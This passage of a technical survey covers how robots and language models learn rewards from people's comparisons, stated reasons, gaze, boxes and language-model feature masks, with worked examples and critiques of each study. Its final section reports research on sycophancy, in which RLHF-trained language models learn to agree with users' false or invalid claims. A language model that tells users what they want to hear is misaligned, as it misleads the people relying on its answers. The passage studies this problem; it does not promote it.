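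Asking people to name a feature does not resolve every ambiguity. With the earlier options, (2, 0) and (1, 1), both features differ by one unit, so the answer again depends only on θ₁ − θ₂. The people with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25) would both name the first feature 62% of the time, so the robot still has to choose its pairs well.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving styles described by seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights, the learner's estimates were closer to the true weights when it asked the extra question, both when the simulated people answered perfectly and when they made mistakes. When they named features at random, the learner did about as well as with comparisons alone.

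Ten students then answered 20 comparisons with the extra question and 20 without it. In ten new driving scenes, they chose between the movements that the two learned rewards produced, and 74% of the time they preferred the movement from the reward learned with the extra question. This is a fair test of what the extra answers add to 20 comparisons, but it doesn't show which kind of question is more efficient, because the method with the extra question received twice as many answers.

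In a small pilot study, people's comparisons were surprisingly more consistent when they also had to name a feature, with an average β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.5, this means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. People reported that the extra question helped them compare. The algorithm had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made the comparisons easier.

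In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than forcing a choice did. But when the researchers built this option into the algorithm that chose the questions, learning became much worse, and they could not fully explain why.

### When silence counts as an answer

If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, a listener will probably conclude that its weight didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) turned this inference into training data in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They also asked people which option was better on each feature separately. They modelled both the overall choice and these single-feature choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and gave the two kinds equal weight in the loss.

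To learn from the features a person doesn't mention, the method swaps the values of those features between the two options and assumes that the person's preference would stay the same. Suppose someone prefers A = (2, 0) to B = (1, 1) and mentions only the first feature. Swapping the second feature gives (2, 1) and (1, 0), and the method adds a comparison in which (2, 1) is preferred. The probability of the original answer increases with θ₁ − θ₂, and the probability of the added answer increases with θ₁ + θ₂. For any value of θ₁, the two answers are jointly most probable when θ₂ = 0.

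One remark can produce many comparisons this way. If four unmentioned features differ between the options, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to swap one or more of them.

The inference fails if the person mentioned only their main reason. Someone with weights (1, 0.5) cares about the second feature half as much as the first, but the added comparison pulls the second feature's weight towards zero. The inference also fails if the person forgot a reason. Suppose they prefer a movement that keeps the cup level and stays far from the laptop to one that tilts the cup and passes close by. Asked why, they mention the cup but forget the laptop. The method then adds a comparison in which they prefer a level cup carried close to the laptop to a tilted cup carried far from it, which may not be their actual preference.

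Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair, assuming that the feature is irrelevant to this particular choice. But a linear reward has one weight per feature, so the comparison created by the swap also affects how the robot treats laptops in other scenes. If the person didn't mention the laptop because both movements kept the same distance from it, the swap carries no such risk, since swapping equal values leaves the comparison unchanged.

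The researchers ran simulations using mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. Both parts of the method helped, and together they learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone did. The gain was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, because the method then had the most irrelevant features to swap and the simulated people never forgot a relevant one.

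The method also did better than comparisons alone when it used real descriptions of flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. This suggests that ordinary, untidy descriptions can help, but the result is an average across 20 reward functions and doesn't show what happened when a description left out something important.

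A study with 36 people produced similar results for the mushrooms. Twelve made only comparisons, 12 also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and 12 did both and also described the important features. But the researchers gave all participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The participants could look up which features mattered, so the study does not show whether people remember to mention everything that matters to them.

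### Tying the reward to the stated reason

The methods of Basu and Peng need a list of named features. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, instead accepts a reason in ordinary words, such as "the cube is larger". A pretrained language model turns the reason into a vector s and the task description into a vector g. Training changes only a second network, which turns each trajectory into a vector z. The trajectory's reward is the dot product z·g.

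The method splits z into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

z(reason) = (z·s / ‖s‖²) s

z(rest) = z − z(reason)

Multiplying each part by g splits the reward in the same way. As an example, let s = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the person prefers trajectory A, with z = (3, 2), to trajectory B, with z = (1, 0):

| Trajectory | Reward from the reason part | Reward from the rest | Total |
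|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A's lead | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The total already favours A, so an ordinary reward model would count this as a good prediction. But more than half of A's lead comes from the part unrelated to the stated reason. ReCouPLe combines three losses to change this:

- The *reason loss* applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the reason part alone. A's lead of 1.2 gives a probability of 77% that the person prefers A, and training tries to raise it.
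- The *consistency loss* has two versions. The strict version penalises the squared difference in the rest, here 1.6² = 2.56, and so pushes it towards zero. The looser version only encourages the reason part's lead to exceed the lead from the rest, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total.
- The *ratio loss* applies when the reason part makes up more than a set fraction of the reward. It stops the network from putting everything into that part and losing other information about the task.

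In the first experiments, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the right trajectory. In a second set of experiments, based on images, the background colour matched the preference during training and the researchers reversed it for the test. The table gives the strict version's results for the cubes and the looser version's for the backgrounds:

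| Task after the colours were swapped | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | Several tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the larger cube | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Placing the larger cube | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Pushing a puck past a wall | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the reward models trained without reasons did worse than chance in the pushing tasks, where they had learned to rely on the background. The choice of loss also mattered, as the looser version scored only 0.63 on picking. The strict version suits cases where one reason explains every comparison, while the looser one suits varied reasons and trajectories that differ in many ways.

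Varying the training tasks also helped. If the robot had learned only to pick up cubes, and the larger cube had always been red, the losses would not have prevented the network from representing redness along the direction for "larger". When a second task reverses the colours, only size fits the shared reason in both tasks. Variety alone was not enough, since the model trained on the same two tasks without reasons reached only 0.60. With four tasks, the advantage of giving reasons was smaller. Picking accuracy was 0.77 with reasons and 0.71 without, and on a pulling task the strict version did slightly worse than the model without reasons.

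The method did not need a reason for every comparison. When a quarter of them had reasons, picking accuracy was 0.78. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved accuracy more with reasons (from 0.73 to 0.91) than without them (from 0.57 to 0.69).

The main limitation is that programs, rather than people, supplied all of these preferences and reasons. In the cube tasks, the program always preferred the trajectory with the larger cube and gave the cube's size as the reason. In the pushing tasks, the program calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the preference, and was more likely to name the components that contributed most. It sometimes named a minor component, but never anything outside the true reward. The results therefore show what a learner can gain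 from reasons that are mostly right, but not whether people's reasons are that accurate.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can explain their own choices. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts this result and adds an experiment on the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models.

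Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers. On four of the 20 trials, they were then shown the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked to justify choosing it. In 91% of these 200 cases, they did not report the swap. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

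A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice. But the experiment doesn't show how often people give false reasons when nobody has swapped their answers. People can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still know what they value, and some of the justifications described the answer the person had originally chosen, even after the swap.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing the weights people report with the weights that best explain their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About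 half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 after excluding these participants.

Participants could have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to estimate the weights accurately. These observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that an observer cannot see. Accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, an article about how parents choose schools, reports that earlier studies found typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

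These numbers support asking people for reasons, especially as Basu and colleagues do, with a short list of features and a question right after the choice. They give less support for drawing conclusions from the features people don't mention. Morris and colleagues listed all nine attributes for their participants, so nobody had to remember one unprompted. The fitted weights also describe what influenced people's choices. If someone cares about a feature but neglects it while choosing, it will get a low weight both in the fit and in an accurate report of how they chose.

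A learner can allow for inaccurate reasons by treating them as noisy evidence. Basu and colleagues' model does this through its separate β, so random errors do little harm. ReCouPLe has no such parameter for how much to trust a reason, and its losses tie the preference to whatever reason the person gives. Consistent errors would be harder for either method to handle. If people always chose the movement on the right of the screen and always gave its smoothness as the reason, further answers would only make the learner more certain that smoothness mattered.

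## Can people show or tell an agent what to attend to and what to ignore?

An agent that copies a person's actions without inferring a reward still has to find out which parts of the scene the person is responding to. Showing it more of the scene can make this harder. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two driving agents that learn from the same recordings, but with the dashboard covered for one of them. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The agent that can see the light learns to brake when it is on, and drives badly, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians.

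Suppose a recording of a driver has 1,000 moments, including ten stops of 20 moments each, and a light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only at the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it, so it predicts 98% of the driver's actions. But an agent that drives by this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

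The light helps predict the driver's action, but the driver doesn't use it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the *latching problem* and traces it to a common cause, since the hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the light. A feature selector like that of Cobo and colleagues would probably keep the light too, but their agent then learned from the game's reward, which would be low if it never braked, while a pure imitator gets no reward to correct it.

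### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, they added the agent's previous action to its input, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. In the original version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the symbol off the screen. Both versions used the same networks and computer-generated demonstrations.

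All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the imitators without the extra information approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, adding the symbol improved the agent's predictions of the expert's moves but made it play worse.

The researchers planted that clue, but a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues had a similar outcome without a planted clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce its results. Two agents learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one also received a record of the car's recent path.

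| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a great deal, but the agent that predicted less well did better on all three driving measures. As with the reward models of Tien and colleagues, measuring accuracy on recorded data did not reveal the mistake.

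As their own remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random parts of its input blanked out, so that it could act on any subset of the features. They then let it act with different subsets and favoured those that earned more reward. In the hill and hopping tasks, this found the true causes and dropped the previous action within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert what to do in the states where the network's action varied most between subsets also worked in those two tasks, but not in the Atari games.

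Both versions need either a reward or an expert available to consult, which plain imitation does not. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid this requirement by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an observation that influences the expert. They demonstrated the method on two simple control systems.

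A person could also just tell the agent that the light doesn't matter. Most methods that use such advice rest on the same idea, which is to change what is irrelevant and penalise the learner if its output changes:

penalty = |output for the original input − output for the altered input|

Suppose the agent's probability of braking is 0.95 with the light on and 0.05 in the same picture with the light off. The penalty is the difference, 0.9. An agent that brakes for the pedestrian gives the same output both times, so its penalty is zero. Applying the penalty requires information about what is irrelevant, which people can convey in several ways.

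### Learning from where people look

An eye tracker can record what people look at as they act, without asking them anything. AGIL, an early method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, gives one part of a network the whole Atari screen and another part a copy showing only the area around the person's gaze. The network averages the two results before choosing an action. In 2021 Saran and colleagues instead penalised the network during training for ignoring regions where the person had looked. A later method by Biswas and colleagues trains the network to represent an image in nearly the same way when everything outside the gaze is blurred, and differently when the part the person looked at is blurred.

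*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods and proposes another, which turns each recorded gaze point into a soft round blob on the image. It also adds fainter, slightly wider blobs from earlier and later frames, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before using them. In the Atari games, a gaze point one frame away counts for 70% as much as the current one, and a point three frames away counts for 34%. Together, the blobs form a *gaze mask* with values between 0 and 1.

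The network has a map of its own. Its last image-processing layer produces many grids of numbers, and averaging their absolute values shows where in the image the layer is most active. Training minimises

loss = imitation error + λ × (mean squared difference between the activity map and the gaze mask)

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The agent needs the gaze only during training.

The researchers justify the loss with a proof that assumes that the person's gaze does not respond to misleading features such as the brake light, and that the network's internal description of the image contains exactly the information in the gaze mask. A policy based on such a description cannot react to the brake light, but it also cannot drive, because knowing that the driver looked at a traffic light doesn't reveal its colour. In practice, the network keeps more information than the gaze mask contains,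 so the proof no longer applies. The loss affects only where the network is active and does not test whether changing the brake light changes the action.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play in 15 Atari games. They trained eight agents per game with each method, both with the ordinary screen and with the previous-action symbol added. The table shows the average gain in score over plain imitation. OREO, which uses no gaze, hides randomly chosen objects during training.

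| Method | Ordinary games | With previous-action symbol |
|---|---|---|
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Penalty for ignored regions (Saran) | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Contrast between blurred images (Biswas) | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| OREO, no gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL together | 21.9% | 29.3% |

GABRIL outperforms OREO only when the screen contains the misleading symbol, as one would expect if gaze helps the agent ignore it. The two methods also work well together, so gaze seems to add something that hiding objects at random does not. But in Demon Attack, adding the symbol cut plain imitation's score from 734 points to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437. In Road Runner and UpNDown, GABRIL made almost no difference.

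In a test with only two games, agents performed reasonably well even when 20% of the recordings included gaze. For a more realistic test, the researchers chose ten tasks in the driving simulator CARLA that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. Trained on 71 minutes of demonstrations, GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones, more than any other method they tried there. They trained only one agent per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

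### What gaze misses

People use things they aren't looking at. A driver may remember a cyclist seen in the mirror several seconds ago, hear a siren, or follow the edge of the lane with peripheral vision. The blobs from neighbouring frames cover only a short part of this memory. People also look at things that don't affect what they do, such as a billboard. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. They told participants to look only at the monitor and discarded episodes in which someone was distracted, so gaze recorded in an ordinary kitchen or car would probably be less reliable.

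Gaze also shows where a person is looking but not which property they are checking. Someone looking at a stove may be checking whether it is hot, how far away it is or whether it is clean. Gaze also marks whatever is close to its target, so if the speedometer is next to the brake light, a glance at one marks both.

Gaze also does not stop an agent from copying its own past actions. Even without a symbol on the screen, the agent can tell from a few consecutive images that the car is slowing down, and it can learn to keep braking because it was braking before. It can do this even while attending to the right part of the road. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this the copycat problem and say their method was not designed for it.

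### Drawing boxes around what matters

Marking an image takes more work than looking at it, but the marks leave out stray glances. In EXPAND, the method introduced in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a person regularly watches a recording of the agent's recent play, labels actions "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. Software detects objects and tracks them from frame to frame, so the person often only has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

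The agent also receives the game's reward, from which it learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. The labels correct these values. Suppose the agent values braking at 5 and accelerating at 3, but the person labels accelerating "good". The loss is 5 − 3 = 2, and it falls to zero once accelerating has the highest value. If the person labels the agent's preferred action "bad", training pushes its value a set margin below that of the next-best action.

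The boxes determine which parts of the picture to alter. EXPAND blurs everything outside them, to several different degrees, and assumes that the person's label still applies to each blurred picture. It also adds the penalty for changed outputs:

penalty = average over actions of |Q(s, a) − Q(blurred s, a)|

If blurring changes the two values from 5 and 3 to 4 and 3.5, the penalty is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The researchers blur the background instead of blacking it out because a black patch can mean something in a game. In their taxi game, for example, the destination is a black square.

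The tests of EXPAND covered the taxi game and four Atari games, and programs supplied the labels and boxes. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with 35% less experience and feedback than methods that used labels alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent without boxes. Blurring the whole picture or cropping it at random did not help, and in some games made the agent worse. The benefit therefore came from knowing which parts of the picture to leave unchanged, not just from having more varied pictures.

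Guan and colleagues also tried training the agent's attention map to match the boxes, which is close to what GABRIL does with gaze. None of those agents learned a useful policy for any of the five games. The researchers suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable for this kind of loss. GABRIL's agents learned from a fixed set of expert actions, which may be why the approach worked there. Penalising changes in the output seems safer when the agent is learning from its own experience.

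The test with human trainers covered only Enduro, a car-racing game, with three runs per method. In at most 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes, or 2,405 without them. The agents trained with boxes did significantly better, so the boxes more than made up for the smaller number of labels. However, Enduro is an easy case because the lanes and cars are plainly visible and the software can outline them. A box around a mug, by contrast, would not show whether its shape, material or contents matter.

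### Asking which changes should make no difference

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when asked for a glass one. Its owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused it. A person can answer that kind of question if the robot shows them what would happen with a different mug.

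The robot asks the owner for one demonstration of the right behaviour. It then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made its existing policy do nearly the same as the demonstration. If swapping the glass mug for a ceramic one is enough, the robot shows the owner this imagined success next to the real failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the robot makes copies of the demonstration with the same actions but mugs of every other material, and trains on all of them.

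This procedure changes the mug to find out what the robot's decision depends on, and asks the owner to find out what the owner's reward depends on. The other methods tend to merge these two senses of relevance. The owner might regard the glass object as a cup and not want the robot to fetch it.

In a pilot study, none of the five participants identified the relevant properties better than chance without such help. In the main study, 20 people judged 12 failures each in three simulated environments. They identified the cause significantly more often after seeing the altered scene, especially in the environment with 29 shapes and 81 colours. Robots retrained on this more accurate feedback also performed better with the same number of demonstrations.

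Participants were less reliable at recognising when a changed property mattered to their goal, such as colour when the goal was to go to the *blue* object. They got this right 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, the robot would have learned to ignore a property it should have used. The researchers assigned the goals and had a program give the demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well people judge what is relevant to their own goals.

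The method needs a list of properties that might matter and software that can edit them convincingly. It also treats each property as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, so it can't handle an owner who accepts blue and green mugs but not red ones.

### Letting a language model choose the features

All these methods take some of a person's time, but a language model can list the relevant features from a one-sentence instruction. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 in this way. The person types an instruction such as "bring me a fruit", and GPT-4 labels each type of object and each colour the robot might encounter as relevant or not. An image editor then sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all other pixels to zero, and the robot learns to imitate demonstrations from this reduced picture.

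In simulated tasks of moving, turning and sweeping objects, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitators and coped better with new colours and added distractors. A robot trained only on "bring me a tomato" and "bring me an apple" could often respond correctly to "bring me a fruit", because GPT-4 first translated the new instruction into a picture of the right object.

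Eighteen people also chose the relevant features themselves, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's list. Editing took significantly less time. Robots performed about as well with the unedited lists as with the edited ones. But three of the researchers had decided which objects counted as, for example, "something to drink water out of", so this result shows that GPT-4's choices matched theirs for ordinary categories. The result would have been the same if some users had wanted something unusual. The simulator also supplied a perfect outline and name for each object. On a real four-legged robot, most failures came from software that found an object but described it badly.

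An instruction often leaves out something the person cares about. Someone who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep clear of electronics. Given only the instruction, GPT-4 would leave a laptop out of the reduced picture of the scene, and the robot could walk into it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) catches such cases by looking for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though their reduced pictures are the same. If a person walks straight past a shirt on the floor but makes a detour around a drill, the instruction doesn't explain the difference. The robot asks GPT-4 which hidden preferences might explain it and how probable each one is. If one stands out, the robot adopts it. Otherwise it asks the person.

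The robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when several explanations are about equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.39 for probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.61 for five equally likely explanations. The researchers set the threshold for asking at 1.0.

When the hidden preference was a common one, such as avoiding hot objects, the method did better on average than using the instruction alone. The advantage was significant in only four of nine scenarios, each with five test scenes. Twelve people then described preferences of their own, such as a favourite food. Robots that asked about these preferences did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's guess, and participants found that stating a preference took much less effort than editing a list of features.

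The robot asks only when GPT-4 is unsure, so it can miss GPT-4's confident mistakes. Suppose someone sweeps around a stove because its surface scratches easily. If GPT-4 is confident that people avoid stoves because they are hot, the robot won't ask, and it will sweep across the stove once it has cooled.

### Penalising sensitivity instead of deleting inputs

Because the language model may be wrong about which features matter, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) penalises the reward model for responding to inputs that seem irrelevant instead of blanking them out. In the paper's task, a robot carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, including the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects. Given a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o produces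 a *mask* m with one entry per number, which is 1 if the number is relevant and 0 if it is not.

The reward model takes the state s and the instruction ℓ. For each number j, the method adds random noise between 0 and 1 to that number alone, which gives an altered state s⁽ʲ⁾. The penalty adds up the resulting changes in reward for the irrelevant numbers:

L(mask) = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|

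The sum runs over all 19 numbers and all states in the demonstrations. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is zero for relevant numbers, so the reward can depend on them without penalty. Training minimises L(IRL) + λ L(mask), where L(IRL) is the usual maximum entropy loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the reward is a weighted sum, adding noise ε to number j changes the reward by |θⱼ| × ε. The noise averages 0.5, so the expected penalty is half the size of the weight. The method therefore pulls the weights of supposedly irrelevant features towards zero, though evidence from the demonstrations can counteract this.

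The demonstrator in the earlier example produced the trajectory with a certain feature in 8 of 10 trials, which gave the feature a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. If the language model wrongly marks this feature as irrelevant, deleting it permanently sets its weight to zero. A penalty of 0.1 × |θ| per demonstration instead subtracts 0.1 from the gradient, so learning stops when the predicted probability of that trajectory reaches 70%, at a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. For an irrelevant feature that appeared in 11 of 20 trials by chance, the gradient at zero is only 0.05, which is smaller than the penalty's 0.1, so the weight stays at zero.

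The main experiments simulated people with 242 different combinations of preferences about five features, each of which a person could seek, avoid or ignore. The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. With correct masks, both deletion and the penalty beat a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, and the problem grew with more demonstrations, but the penalty still matched or beat the model without masks. On average, the model without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably to the penalty method.

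Instructions are often too vague to yield a good mask. To test this, the researchers shortened them to phrases such as "Stay away" or just "Table". GPT-5 then compared the person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposed a fuller instruction. In 76.4% of cases, its proposals included the right one. The masks improved too, though not in every respect:

| Instruction | Share of entries marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant entries that were marked |
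|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant entries from the masks, but the masks still missed about one relevant entry in eight. This kind of error harms deletion most, because the lost information can't be recovered. With clarified instructions, the penalty method predicted new preferences best, but the researchers had trained it on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a robot in someone's home couldn't identify.

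For a test on a physical robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The test measured how much true reward was lost by choosing the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest. Compared with the reward model without masks, the penalty method reduced this loss by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o. Imperfect masks thus kept most of the benefit, at least for a scene with a handful of objects and preferences that fit into a short sentence.

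### Whose judgement does the robot learn?

When a language model supplies the mask, the robot learns what matters to the person partly from text that other people wrote. Peng and colleagues say language models have sensible expectations about "typical" preferences. Those expectations are good enough for many features, but preferences can differ even in simple tasks, as they did among the participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study.

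A demonstration can move the language model away from the typical answer. When Amin and colleagues tested *GIFT* without the intention inferred from demonstrations, the language model often treated relevant objects as irrelevant. The researchers had it judge the objects ten times and kept the most common answer, which removes occasional errors but not those the model makes every time. They also warn that language models can amplify biases in their training data.

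Suppose someone wants a robot to keep coffee away from the apple on the table because a child is about to eat it. A language model given only the instruction "bring me the coffee" would probably mark the apple as irrelevant. If the robot then deletes the apple from its input, no demonstration can teach it to avoid the apple. A robot using the methods of Merker and colleagues, which also let a language model screen out features, would be unlikely to ask about it. Letting people edit the list of relevant features would solve the problem only if they notice that the apple is missing.

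The effect of a penalty depends on how consistently the person acts. If they keep the cup away from the apple in 8 of 10 demonstrations, the penalty from the earlier example reduces the weight from 1.39 to 0.85, and the robot still avoids the apple. If they do so in only 6 of 10, the weight without the penalty is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gradient at zero is then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which the penalty cancels exactly, so the robot treats the person as indifferent. If someone demonstrates a common preference just as inconsistently, their weight is not reduced, because the language model marks the feature as relevant.

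## Which features do human ratings teach language models to favour?

The language models that produce masks for robots were themselves trained on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then use its scores to train the language model. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, but text comes with no list of features. Two answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy, layout and many other features, and the reward model usually gives each answer a single score that covers all of them.

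Even a small bonus for a feature matters, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which

P(new) ∝ P(old) × exp(c × reward)

P(old) and P(new) are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and c sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. After training, the model agrees 41% of the time with c = 1 and 76% of the time with c = 4. Training with a large c can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can become much more likely.

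### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They listed 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on each one. A feature counted as 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 otherwise. They then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworker's choice from a weighted sum of these values. This is the Bradley-Terry model with named features.

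The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (roughly 72%). No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also improved an answer's chance of winning. Matching stated beliefs and matching implied beliefs were listed as two features, but the researchers could not cleanly separate their effects from the data, so they reported the combined effect.

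A weighted sum also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at these cases separately. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Besides HH-RLHF, they used votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where users compare two models' answers, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

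| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the remaining preference for agreement is harmless, since a good answer should confirm a true claim. This weakens the evidence that raters reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. These comparisons also don't control for other features, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or longer.

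When users in a dataset are mostly right, good answers tend to agree with them. A reward model trained on that data may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong, which is another example of causal confusion. Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. In tests with 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

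Recent reward models still have such biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality ones and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found that reward models favoured the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of the answers, biases that earlier lists had missed. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the question as features to reward models for HH-RLHF. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, but combinations of them influenced the predictions. A regression with one weight per feature would miss these combined effects.

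### Finding features without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from the answers themselves, because a list of features written in advance cannot reveal a preference nobody thought of. A text-embedding model first turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other shows how the two answers differ, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

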